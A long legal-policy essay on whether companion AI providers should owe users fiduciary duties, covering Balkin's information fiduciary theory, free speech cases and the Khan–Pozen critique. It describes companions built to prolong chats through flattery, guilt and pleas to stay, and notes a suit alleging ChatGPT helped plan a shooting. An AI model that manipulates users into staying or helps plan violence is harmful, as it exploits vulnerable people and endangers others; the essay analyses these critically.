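# Should providers of companion AI owe their users fiduciary duties?

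## Companion AI and what a fiduciary owes

Companion AI is software that people talk to for friendship, romance or emotional support. It includes apps built for that purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, and general assistants such as ChatGPT when people regularly use them this way. The provider is the company that trains, configures, prices and changes the system, and it often earns more when users stay longer or come back more often. Some scholars and legislators therefore want the law to treat providers as fiduciaries. A fiduciary is a person or company, such as a trustee or a lawyer, who must act in the interests of someone who depends on them and put those interests ahead of their own.

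### Products and users

Dedicated companions run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Most use a chat window like text messaging, though a growing number add realistic voices or animated faces. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, collects the promises providers make about them. Replika's website offers a companion who is "always on your side". Lovey-Dovey, a Japanese app aimed at women and the highest-earning companion product of 2025, advertises heartfelt advice and romantic chat. Elon Musk's xAI gave paying subscribers to its Grok chatbot flirtatious animated characters.

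General assistants can also become companions without being advertised as such. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a noticeably warm general-purpose model, with GPT-5. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

A definition of companion AI limited to dedicated apps would miss most companion use. The best recent figures for American adults come from Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey conducted that May. It found that 27% of adult internet users had turned to a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven social or personal purposes. Of these users, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% Character.AI. The 27% is a broad count because amusement is one of the seven purposes. Within the group, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or roughly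 5% and 2% of adult internet users. Attachment was more common than those two uses suggest, as 31% of the group considered their chatbot a friend, 39% had told it things they would not tell other people, and 24% said they would miss it a lot.

Using AI as a companion is more common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few of the companion users were friendless. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to the chatbot, whether the chatbot had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both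 the loneliness and the chatbot use.

### How providers earn

Dedicated companion apps are a small business by technology industry standards. Claypool cites the data firm Appfigures, which counted 337 revenue-earning companion products worldwide, more than a third of them released in 2025, and projected their combined 2025 revenue at just over $120 million.

Character.AI's chief executive described the company's finances to a bankruptcy court in October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the figures from the news site 404 Media. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in their best month. The company added advertising inside the app in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that advertising revenue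 rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month within thirteen months. But computing power cost the company about $10 million a month in 2025.

These sources of income give providers different incentives. Advertisers pay for attention, so longer chats give the provider more to sell. A flat subscription brings in the same amount however long the user talks, and every reply uses computing power, so the heaviest users are the most expensive to serve. A provider that relies on subscriptions needs renewals more than long chats, although a user who feels attached is presumably more likely to renew.

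Users' conversations are also valuable to providers. Browning (2026), in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, explains that developers use chats to make later versions more engaging and human-like, and build in features, such as probing questions, that prolong conversations and so yield more material. Companies can also share users' disclosures with third parties for targeted advertising. In the Elon University survey, only 31% of companion users had a lot of trust or complete trust that their conversations were private.

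None of this proves that providers harm their users. People may want long conversations, and any good product keeps its customers. Fiduciary law matters here because it deals with a situation that can exist before any harm does, in which one party makes decisions that affect another, stands to gain from them, and is hard to monitor.

### When a relationship is fiduciary

Accounts of fiduciary duty usually start with a person who needs someone else's judgment and cannot check it. A patient who agrees to an operation, for example, generally cannot tell whether it was the right one or merely a profitable one. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) uses this example to explain why societies do not leave doctors and patients to bargain as buyer and seller. Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court, gave the best-known statement of the standard in *Meinhard v. Salmon*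 (1928), where he held trustees to "something stricter than the morals of the market place". The privacy scholar Daniel Solove quotes the line in an essay for his training company, TeachPrivacy, and sees unequal power as the central concern of fiduciary law.

Three elements recur in accounts of the fiduciary relationship. The fiduciary has discretion over matters important to another person, usually called the beneficiary. The beneficiary is vulnerable to how the fiduciary uses that discretion and cannot adequately protect themselves. The fiduciary has also undertaken, in words or by conduct, to act for the beneficiary, who reasonably relies on that undertaking.

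Whether someone is a fiduciary depends largely on whether they have undertaken to act for another's benefit. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that employers have wide discretion over interests central to their employees' lives without being their fiduciaries. Power over a dependent person is therefore not enough to create a fiduciary duty. A trustee has agreed to manage the trust's property for the beneficiary's benefit, but an employer has not ordinarily agreed to run the business for the benefit of its employees.

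Some relationships are fiduciary by status. Anyone who becomes a trustee or takes on a client as a lawyer owes fiduciary duties from that moment, without proof that the particular client was trusting or dependent. In other cases, a court decides whether a relationship is fiduciary by looking at how the parties dealt with each other. Solove stresses that judges in these cases weigh factors rather than apply a closed list, so they can recognise new kinds of fiduciary. Jack Balkin draws on this flexibility in proposing to treat companies that hold personal data as "information fiduciaries".

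Companion AI fits none of the established status categories of fiduciary relationship, and Erickson states that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. A provider would owe the duty only if a legislature imposed it by statute or a court found the relationship fiduciary on its facts. Whether the facts support such a finding is disputed.

### The duties

Scholars divide fiduciary duties slightly differently. Lange lists loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and mentions that others treat good faith as part of loyalty. Solove treats confidentiality as a separate duty. Four of these duties matter most for a product that people confide in.

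- **Loyalty** is the duty not to put one's own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the beneficiary's. It is the duty that most sharply separates fiduciaries from everyone else.
- **Care** is the duty to act with reasonable competence and caution. Lange gives it an investigative side as well: a fiduciary must find out what it reasonably could about the beneficiary's situation. On that view, a provider whose chat logs would reveal users sliding into delusion cannot excuse itself by never having looked.
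- **Confidentiality** is the duty to keep what the beneficiary discloses from others and not to exploit it. Outsiders can be liable too. Solove cites *Hammonds v. Aetna* (1965), a case in a federal court in Ohio about an insurance company that had induced a doctor to betray a patient's confidence.
- **Candour** is the duty to tell the beneficiary the facts that they need in order to protect themselves. It applies at the start of the relationship and again whenever something important changes, which for a companion might include a new model or a change to what it remembers.

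Loyalty comes with two stricter rules. A fiduciary may not act where its own interests conflict with the beneficiary's, and it may not keep an unauthorised profit from its position. Both rules allow for informed consent. A doctor with a financial interest in a drug trial may still recommend it to a patient who knows of the interest and agrees. Fiduciaries may also charge for their work. A lawyer's agreed fee is an authorised profit, and a companion AI's openly stated subscription price could presumably be one too.

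The limits of consent are less clear. Erickson argues that a conversational agent should disclose its conflicts of interest, avoid them or decline to answer. Lange is less confident in disclosure when the conflict is part of how the product works, and argues that the fiduciary must instead eliminate the conflict if it can. If it cannot, it must neutralise the conflict so that its own interest no longer shapes its decisions, or stop the activity if that also fails.

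A beneficiary can establish a breach of loyalty without proving a loss. Suppose, in an example from Lange with figures added, that a trustee invests $100,000 of trust money in a company in which she privately owns shares. The trust's stake grows to $150,000, and the investment raises the value of her own shares by $30,000. The beneficiary is better off, and the trustee may have sincerely believed that the company was the best choice available. She still breached her duty, because she stood to gain personally from the decision when she made it. She would not have breached it if she had explained her interest beforehand and obtained the beneficiary's informed agreement.

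The rule is less harsh than it can seem, because without it a beneficiary claiming a loss would have to prove what a trustee with no shares in the company would have done with the money, and the trustee is the person best placed to know. Users of a companion AI are in a worse position. They cannot see the provider's training data or internal tests, and they cannot compare the replies they got with those a differently trained system would have given.

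A court can order a fiduciary to compensate the beneficiary for a loss, and it can undo a transaction that the fiduciary entered into under a conflict of interest. It can also order disgorgement, which takes away the fiduciary's gain from the breach whether or not the beneficiary lost anything. The trustee in the example would owe no compensation but could have to hand over her $30,000. Someone who sues a fiduciary for incompetence alone, however, ordinarily recovers only the loss that the incompetence caused.

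### How this differs from other law

Providers are already subject to several bodies of law, and much of the case for a fiduciary duty depends on what these leave out. Contract law holds each side to the terms it accepted and otherwise leaves both free to pursue their own advantage. Lange notes that some scholars see less of a gap between contract and fiduciary duties, including Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who regard fiduciary duties as default contract terms that the parties would have chosen if they had bargained over them.

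Negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care and compensates people injured by carelessness, but a careful company may still favour its own interests over its users'. Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries caused by a defective design or a missing warning. Browning raises the possibility of applying it to companion chatbots, but like negligence law, it generally applies only after someone has been injured. Consumer protection law forbids sellers to deceive their customers or treat them unfairly, but an honest seller may still promote whatever earns it the most.

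A provider could therefore keep to its terms of service, test its product carefully, warn of known dangers and tell no lies, yet still tune its companion to increase its revenue when the user would be better off logging out. A duty of loyalty is meant to address that case. Whether companion providers should owe this duty depends on three questions. The first is whether the relationship qualifies as fiduciary, given that the nearest thing to an undertaking may be a slogan and a chatbot's affectionate manner. The second is whether the duty would change engagement optimisation, the practice of training or configuring a system to increase time spent, messages sent, return visits or renewals. The third is whether users or regulators could enforce the duty against companies whose design decisions they cannot see, and which may, like Character.AI, run out of money.

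## Balkin's information fiduciary proposal and its free speech argument

Jack Balkin, a constitutional law professor at Yale, developed the idea of the information fiduciary for search engines and social networks, years before companion chatbots were common. He wanted privacy laws that American courts would not strike down as restrictions on free speech. Companion AI is a hard case for the idea because the provider collects users' secrets, as a social network does, and its product also generates the words they read.

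### From doctors to online companies

Trustees usually look after money or property. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, a post on his blog Balkinization, Balkin (2014) considers people who are entrusted with information instead. Lawyers, doctors and accountants learn facts that could badly damage their clients, and clients can sue them for revealing or exploiting those facts. Balkin calls these professionals information fiduciaries and argues that some online companies are now in the same position.

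Clients rely on a professional's skill and cannot easily check the work, which the professional encourages them to trust. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Balkin compared users of online services to these clients. According to the abstract he posted on Balkinization, many of these companies keep their operations secret while encouraging people to trust them, and users cannot monitor what happens to their information.

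A later lecture turns this into a test. Balkin (2018), in *The First Amendment in the Second Gilded Age*, names four features that commonly lead the law to recognise a fiduciary relationship:

- The company provides a service that depends on special expertise.
- It knows far more about its customers than they know about it.
- That knowledge makes the customers vulnerable.
- Customers have to trust the company to get the benefit of the service.

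The last three apply unusually strongly to a companion app, because people tell it things they would not tell anyone else and get little from it if they hold back. Expertise fits less well, unless the app presents itself as a therapist. The list also omits an undertaking to act for the user, which distinguishes a trustee from an employer. Balkin comes closest to including one when he says that companies invite trust.

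Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, thinks the original proposal went wrong here because digital platforms have no defined purpose and their users do not delegate anything meaningful to them. He thinks AI systems that companies market as advisers or therapists are better candidates for fiduciary duties. A companion's role is often vaguer. Jonathan Zittrain, who worked with Balkin on the proposal, and Josh Joseph have suggested a partial remedy for young users. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, they propose that providers make minors choose the chatbot's role at the start of a conversation.

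Balkin derives three duties from this analogy. The duties of care and confidentiality require a company to keep personal data secure and to share it only with others who accept the same obligations, so that the duties "run with the data". The duty of loyalty forbids the company to use the data to benefit itself at its users' expense. All three apply in addition to the contract, because a company could otherwise abolish them by rewriting its privacy policy.

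Balkin would also require the government to get a warrant for user information held by an information fiduciary. Under the third-party doctrine in American law, people generally lose their constitutional expectation of privacy in information they give to a company, and the government can often get it without a warrant. For someone who has spent months confiding in a chatbot, a warrant requirement could matter as much as any limit on advertising.

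Balkin rejects the objection that only professions older than the First Amendment (1791) can carry fiduciary duties, because the law has recognised many fiduciaries since then. So far, the information fiduciary exists mainly in scholarship. An older LPE Project post, *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*, reported that no court had yet identified one at common law. A Senate bill, the Data Care Act, took up the idea, but Marks writes that the proposal "never took hold in law".

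### Duties narrower than a doctor's

In the 2014 post, Balkin says companies' obligations should depend on the service they provide and on "the kinds of dependence they produce and encourage in their end users". He does not want Facebook to owe its users the same duties a paediatrician owes patients. He expects online companies to have weaker duties of candour and looser limits on self-dealing, partly because they rely on trade secrets. He does not use size as a criterion, so a small company could be an information fiduciary and a large one might not be.

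Balkin's treatment of advertising shows how much looser the limits are. He acknowledges that a social network that matches users with advertisers has a conflict of interest, but he would still allow targeted advertising because it pays for free services and because a ban might violate the First Amendment. He would instead require companies to act in good faith, supervise the partners they share data with, and not manipulate or harm users for profit.

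This gives up much of the strictness of ordinary fiduciary law. An ordinary trustee can breach her duty by acting under an undisclosed conflict of interest, even if the trust profits. Under Balkin's proposal, a company may keep its conflict of interest and make money from it. The user would have to show that the company also manipulated or harmed someone, which is hard for a person who cannot see how the system works.

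Balkin's main example of a betrayal is the Cambridge Analytica affair. Aleksandr Kogan, a data scientist, paid about 300,000 people a dollar each to take a personality quiz that they entered through their Facebook accounts. Facebook's rules at the time apparently let Kogan collect data on them and all their friends, some 87 million people altogether, and he passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Balkin concludes that Facebook failed in all three duties. It had not properly vetted or audited its partners or bound them to equivalent duties, and it had let outsiders manipulate its users because many such arrangements brought in revenue. It was also slow to get the data back. But he does not regard targeted political advertising as a scandal in itself.

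Under Balkin's proposal, a companion provider that sold intimate transcripts to an unvetted data broker would clearly breach its duties. It is harder to say how Balkin would judge a companion that showed a gambling advertisement to a user who had just confided that he was in debt. That could be permissible targeting or forbidden manipulation, and Balkin acknowledges that much about the duties remains to be worked out. His criterion does point towards a stricter rule for companions than for search engines, because companion providers deliberately encourage emotional dependence.

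### The bargain with companies

Lawmakers would struggle to say in advance which online services are fiduciaries, so Zittrain suggested letting companies volunteer in return for some legal benefit. He and Balkin developed the idea in an essay for *The Atlantic*, which Balkin quotes in Balkinization's *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (2016). A company that signed up would give security and privacy guarantees and disclose breaches. It would promise not to use personal data to discriminate unfairly or to abuse users' trust, and would share data only with others who had accepted similar rules. In return, federal law would displace many state and local laws that otherwise applied to it.

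They modeled their proposal, the Digital Millennium Privacy Act, on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which shelters online services from some copyright claims if the services follow a set procedure. Companies that declined would remain subject to state law and to lawsuits under it.

By 2020 Balkin was proposing a different exchange, in which platforms would keep their immunity for what their users post only if they accepted fiduciary duties, let other applications connect to their services, and opened their algorithms to government inspectors. In the abstract of his restatement, *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Fiduciaries* (2020), he describes that immunity as a subsidy to which government may attach conditions. He also maintains, against an objection from corporate law, that managers could honour the fiduciary duties without betraying their shareholders.

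Neither version suits companion AI especially well. Immunity from liability for other people's posts is worth less to a company whose own model writes the text. Relief from state law would be worth much more, but users would lose whatever protection their states had given them. A voluntary scheme also attracts the companies that expect the duty to cost them little, so a provider whose revenue depended on keeping lonely people talking would have the strongest reason to stay out. Government inspection is the most useful part for companion AI, because users cannot examine a provider's training methods themselves.

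### What the free speech argument has to do

The First Amendment bars American governments from abridging freedom of speech, and companies can invoke it too. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court used it to strike down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and disclosure of doctors' prescription records. Balkin expected technology companies to challenge any serious privacy statute on the same ground, arguing that data is speech.

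He answers that the relationship between the parties changes what the state may regulate. A stranger who learns of someone's illness may have a constitutional right to talk about it, but the patient's doctor generally does not, because the doctor obtained the information by accepting a position of trust. If an online company holds data on similar terms, a law against misusing the data enforces that trust rather than censoring a speaker. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* quotes the 2016 article's cautious wording, that the First Amendment permits "somewhat greater regulation" of information fiduciaries.

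This argument is strongest for speech *about* a client. What a companion AI says *to* its user raises a separate problem. States have long regulated professional advice, most obviously by letting patients sue for malpractice, but the Supreme Court has recently made it harder for states to control what professionals say.

The Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* in March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who practised only by talking, had challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, which is therapy that tries to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. SCOTUSblog reports that the justices held 8 to 1 that the ban discriminated against her because of the views she expressed, and that the lower courts had to apply strict scrutiny. That test requires a state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive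 it. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) adds that the majority rejected Colorado's claim to be regulating professional conduct with only an incidental effect on speech.

Lawyers disagree about how far *Chiles v. Salazar* reaches. The majority called the question "a narrow one" (quoted in The Daily Signal's *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*). Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) expects the decision to weaken states' defences of other medical laws. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, warned that treatments consisting only of speech might become "effectively unregulatable", even through malpractice suits (quoted in CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban*).

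*Chiles* does not affect Balkin's argument about confidences, since nobody in the case had revealed a client's secrets. It does weaken any attempt to justify control over a companion's replies by comparing the companion with a therapist. If a state has to meet strict scrutiny when it tells a licensed counsellor which views to avoid, it will not escape that test by calling a chatbot provider a fiduciary. A duty of loyalty has a better chance of being upheld than Colorado's ban because it does not favour any view on any subject. It would apply equally to a companion that exploited a user's religious faith to sell subscriptions and to one that exploited his atheism.

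### Is a chatbot's output speech?

If a chatbot's replies were not speech, courts would not need Balkin's argument for them. The leading ruling on this question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought against the maker of Character.AI after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, and Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025. The Associated Press report on the ruling, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025), included the qualification "at least for now".

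Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to call chatbot output speech at that stage of the case, but she did not hold that it is unprotected. She complained that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" qualified. The company had relied mainly on its users' right to receive information, and she accepted that it could assert that right for them. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out the oddity of letting the company defend a right to receive speech when the court would not yet call the chatbot's output speech.

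The order drew heavy criticism. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), Eric Goldman objects that strings of words are speech by definition, and that the only sensible question for a court is who is speaking. Conway had found support in a concurrence in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett speculated about AI, and Goldman replies that a concurrence is not law. He also criticizes Conway's distinction between defects in the app, which Garcia could sue over, and ideas expressed within it, which she could not, arguing that an app's design is part of what its developer expresses.

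Outside groups had disagreed on the same issue. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that language models have no human intent and produce text by statistical methods, so their output should not count as speech. EFF, a digital rights organisation, argued that the output can reflect choices made by developers and users. FIRE, a free speech group, urged higher courts to step in quickly. The parties settled before an appeal could resolve the issue, so *Garcia* remains one trial judge's provisional view. OpenAI has since raised the First Amendment in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

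The most useful later ruling concerns California's SB 976, which limits the personalised feeds that social media platforms may show to minors. TikTok, Meta and Google asked a federal court to suspend those limits, and in August 2026 the judge refused (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, says the court accepted its argument that removing hate speech expresses a platform's judgment but promoting whatever keeps people scrolling does not. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) argues that it is absurd to protect blocking speech but not recommending it. The order decides only whether California may enforce the limits while the case continues.

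EPIC's distinction would considerably help the case for a duty of loyalty if it applied to chatbots, but it fits them imperfectly. A feed ranks posts that other people wrote, whereas a companion generates its own sentences. The goal of prolonging conversations expresses no message, but training a companion to do so changes what it says. It may ask more questions, flatter users more and be slower to end conversations.

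### The case for full protection

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, makes the fullest argument that the First Amendment protects AI output. He first argues from readers' right to receive ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Americans may therefore receive ideas from a source the government distrusts, and Barthold sees no reason to exclude a language model. He adds that developers make editorial choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and write its guardrails. He concludes that most current proposals, including bans on AI companions for minors, are unconstitutional.

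He applied this to chatbot personality at a panel that NetCaucus (2026) held on Capitol Hill in September, after he had moved to the trade group NetChoice. He said that deciding how agreeable a model should be is expressive. Megan Iorio of EPIC, who spoke before him, took a middle position. She said that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it is not, and that the two are hard to tell apart.

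Barthold's point about readers is hard to dismiss. Adults who enjoy an affectionate companion have an interest in hearing it, and a provider unsure what loyalty required might make its product colder for everyone. He cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court refused to hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop because booksellers' caution would have limited what the public could read. The exception for informed consent partly addresses this concern. A consent screen somewhat resembles the card in *Lamont*, but the post office intervened because it disapproved of the ideas in the mail, whereas a duty of loyalty would make the provider disclose its own financial interest.

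His claim about editorial choice proves less. A developer who gives a companion a dry sense of humour has made a choice about expression, but that does not make every business goal behind the training expressive. Otherwise, a company could turn any commercial decision into protected speech by carrying it out through a chatbot. A loyalty rule is therefore probably safest from a free speech challenge when it governs what providers do with users' confidences and what they train their systems to achieve, and most open to one when it lists things a companion may not say.

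### What a duty based on data leaves out

Balkin's theory deals well with the misuse of confidences. Suppose a companion learns that a user is loneliest on Sunday evenings, after his children return to their mother, and the provider uses this to time a subscription offer. This is disloyalty in Balkin's sense, because the provider is using what the user disclosed against him for profit. The theory would also cover the sale of his chats and a business partner's misuse of them.

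A companion that remembers nothing about anyone and answers every goodbye with the same hurt plea to stay may keep the same man from leaving just as effectively, without using any information about him. In the 2014 post, Balkin considers the dependence a company encourages when he discusses who should owe duties and how strict they should be. But the duties concern what companies do with data. Even the lecture's ban on manipulating users appears as a limit on the use of customers' data. The duties therefore largely don't cover attachment that comes from a warm voice, constant availability and a persona that professes love.

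Training on users' conversations is a borderline case. A provider may learn from millions of chats which phrases keep people talking and build those phrases into the next version. It has used personal data for its own benefit, possibly at the expense of users as a group, but the person who hears the phrases may never have disclosed anything. Balkin's wording could cover this, but a user would struggle to trace a particular reply to something anyone said in confidence.

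Balkin's more recent work goes beyond data. According to Marks's summary, he and Ian Ayres argue that the law should treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and judge them by objective standards, including fiduciary standards where an AI performs a fiduciary's function. A fiduciary duty could then cover the persona itself, if a court regarded companionship as a fiduciary's function.

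## Khan and Pozen's critique and how it fares for companion AI

Balkin's proposal met little academic resistance until 2019, when Lina Khan and David Pozen, both then at Columbia Law School, criticized it in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency. Khan and Pozen agreed with Balkin that the law should address the harms from dominant platforms, but doubted that fiduciary duties were the right way to do it. When Pozen announced the draft on Balkin's own blog, in a post titled *Balkanization on Balkinization*, he called the proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair".

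Many scholars accepted the critique. The fullest reply was *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) by Andrew Tuch, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis. Tuch wanted to clear away objections he considered unsound so that lawmakers could judge Balkin's model on its merits. He did not set out to promote the model.

Both sides were thinking mainly of Facebook. Companion AI changes some of the facts they relied on, because its users often pay, talk to the product one to one and have a reason to tell it secrets. (Khan and Pozen also doubted that the fiduciary label would help a law survive a free speech challenge, and *Chiles v. Salazar* has since given that doubt more force.)

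### Two readings of loyalty

Much of the dispute comes from using "loyalty" for two different duties. On a thin reading, a company must not betray its users. It may seek profit, but not by manipulating them or using what it knows about them against them. On a thick reading, the company must serve its users' best interests and put them ahead of profit when the two conflict. Balkin expressed both duties in his 2014 post, where he said that a fiduciary acts in the beneficiary's interest and, at the very least, does not act against it.

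Suppose a man talks to a companion for four hours every night and has stopped seeing his friends. Under the thin duty, the provider may not train the companion to make him feel guilty for leaving, or use his confessions to time a sales pitch, but it may otherwise let him carry on. Under the thick duty, the provider would have to consider whether four hours a night is good for him and, if it is not, design the companion to encourage him to see his friends again, even if the provider loses his subscription as a result.

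In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog ask whether loyalty should mean obedience or a pledge to decide in people's best interests. The man wants his four hours, so an obedient companion would give them to him. Because people use companion AI precisely for its constant availability, obedience may protect them less than a pledge to decide in their best interests.

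Khan and Pozen usually mean the thick duty. They think a duty is hardly fiduciary unless the company must put users' interests "above all other interests". Balkin's remark that companies should not behave like con artists is much closer to the thin duty.

### Directors who already serve shareholders

Facebook is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law makes its directors fiduciaries of the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argue that these directors cannot also serve users. In passages that Tuch quotes, they write that addictive use and inflammatory posts are good for Facebook's business. If Facebook put its users first, it would make the site less addictive, play down sensational material and protect privacy better. Each of these changes would threaten its profits, so the directors would fail the shareholders by making them.

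Khan and Pozen considered four ways to resolve the conflict between a duty to users and directors' duty to shareholders. Directors could put users first, but Khan and Pozen thought Delaware law ruled that out. Directors could argue that users' trust is profitable in the long run, but if Facebook's board believed this, it would presumably have made the changes already. Legislators could rewrite corporate law, which Balkin had not asked them to do. Or the duty to users could give way whenever it seriously threatened the value of the firm. Khan and Pozen suspected that Balkin's supporters had tacitly settled for this last option, and they questioned what purpose such a duty would serve.

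Tuch replies that Khan and Pozen have confused the company with its directors. Balkin would impose duties on Facebook, whereas corporate law imposes duties on the people who run it, so nobody owes two conflicting sets of duties. Financial companies have long worked this way. Goldman Sachs, a Delaware corporation like Facebook, manages more than $1 trillion for clients to whom it owes fiduciary duties, while its directors owe theirs to Goldman and its shareholders. In *EBC I v. Goldman Sachs* (2005), New York's highest court accepted that the bank could owe fiduciary duties to eToys, an online toy shop whose shares it had brought to market. Goldman would have gained from arguing that its directors' duties ruled this out, but neither its briefs nor the court mentioned them.

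Directors also have more freedom than Khan and Pozen suggest. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith and in what they believed to be the company's interests, and seldom look further. Directors face serious legal risk mainly when they admit that they were not trying to make money for shareholders. Henry Ford came close to admitting this in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), after he stopped special dividends while expanding the business and cutting the price of his cars. Jonathan Macey, a corporate law scholar whom Tuch quotes, says that profit maximisation is widely discussed but has not been enforced in any other case.

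Tuch's best argument is that directors have to pursue profit within the law. A director who knowingly makes a company break the law is disloyal to the company, even if the company profits. If a statute required a provider to be loyal to its users, corporate law would support the users' claim, because the provider's directors would have to see that it complied. Tuch adds that directors could be personally liable if they deliberately ignored the duty.

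Balkin seems to have moved towards this view. Khan and Pozen reported in 2019 that Balkin had assumed in conversation that his proposal would require cutting back directors' duties. By 2020 he was calling the model "fully consistent" with those duties, according to the abstract that barnoldlaw reproduces.

A later Delaware case confirms part of what Khan and Pozen feared. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder sued the directors of Meta, Facebook's parent company, for pursuing profit in ways that damaged the wider economy and therefore investors who own shares in many companies. Midpage's summary of the case lists harm to young people's mental health among the allegations. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because directors owe their duties to a single company and its shareholders. Corporate law by itself therefore gives a companion provider's board little reason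 to care about a user's loneliness unless it affects the company's value. But the ruling doesn't undermine Tuch's argument, which concerns what directors must do once another law binds the company.

Serwin, Richards and colleagues (2026) argue in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* that Tuch only partly answers the critique, and that Delaware law already contains a kind of data loyalty. They say that because companies now depend on personal data, directors must make sure that using it does not expose the company to foreseeable liability, or even to foreseeable changes in the law. A companion provider's board might breach this duty if it ignored where its training chats came from. But directors owe the duty to the company, so the people who wrote the chats could not sue for the breach.

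Tuch has the stronger legal argument, and companion AI doesn't change that. A thin duty to users barely conflicts with directors' duties to shareholders, because it is one more prohibition for the company to obey, like a ban on false advertising. A thick duty still raises a practical worry. Pozen told Andy Fitch in a 2020 interview that directors would go on favouring shareholders unless a reform gave them "no legal choice on a business matter". A statute that required a provider to serve users' best interests, but let the board decide what those were, would leave directors a good deal of choice.

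### Businesses that sell attention

A company can have strong commercial reasons to be disloyal to its users even when no law prevents it from being loyal. Khan and Pozen point out that advertisers are Facebook's only paying customers (*Symposium*, a summary of their article for the blog of the LPE Project, a network of scholars who study law and economic power). In the article itself, they argue that fiduciary law cannot tolerate a company whose way of making money is fundamentally at odds with the welfare of the people it serves, and they include businesses built on behaviourally targeted advertising in this category.

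Other contributors to the blog's symposium agreed. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, recalls that Facebook let game developers make it possible for children to run up large bills on their parents' credit cards. Facebook employees called these children "whales", the casino industry's word for big spenders. Cohen, in *Scaling Trust and Other Fictions*, sees an "emptiness" in any plan that calls a platform a fiduciary but leaves its business model unchanged.

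Tuch replies that fiduciary law exists because people who manage others' affairs are tempted to serve themselves, so a strong temptation is a reason to impose the duty. He again points to finance, where Morgan Stanley's head of mergers once said, "We are all totally conflicted—get used to it." Bankers may be more tempted than Facebook's employees, because their pay often depends on the profits they bring in. Tuch also asks why Khan and Pozen, who want technology companies to change, should complain if a duty of loyalty forced those companies to change how they make money.

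Tuch's comparison with finance supports his argument less than he suggests. A fund manager who charges a percentage of a client's savings earns more when the savings grow, so they share at least one interest. The provider of an advertising-funded companion earns more when the user talks for longer, whether or not the user benefits. Tuch also observes that the big financial firms have kept their business models largely intact under fiduciary duties. The duties therefore need not destroy a business, but they can leave substantial conflicts of interest in place, partly because clients can consent to them. If companion providers could obtain that consent with a checkbox, users would gain little from the duties.

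Tuch doubts that Balkin's supporters want duties that users can waive. Duties they couldn't waive would burden the companies much more, and by 2020 Balkin accepted that his model would "transform existing business models". Jonathan Zittrain, by contrast, had earlier promised protection without "heavy-handed government intervention", which Khan and Pozen reasonably took as a sign that little would change.

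Companies can survive such a change. Serwin and colleagues describe what happened in 2021, when Apple began requiring apps to get users' consent before tracking them across other apps. Meta told investors it would lose about $10 billion in 2022 revenue, and it rebuilt its advertising systems to work with less data about individuals. A small companion company with thin margins might not manage as well.

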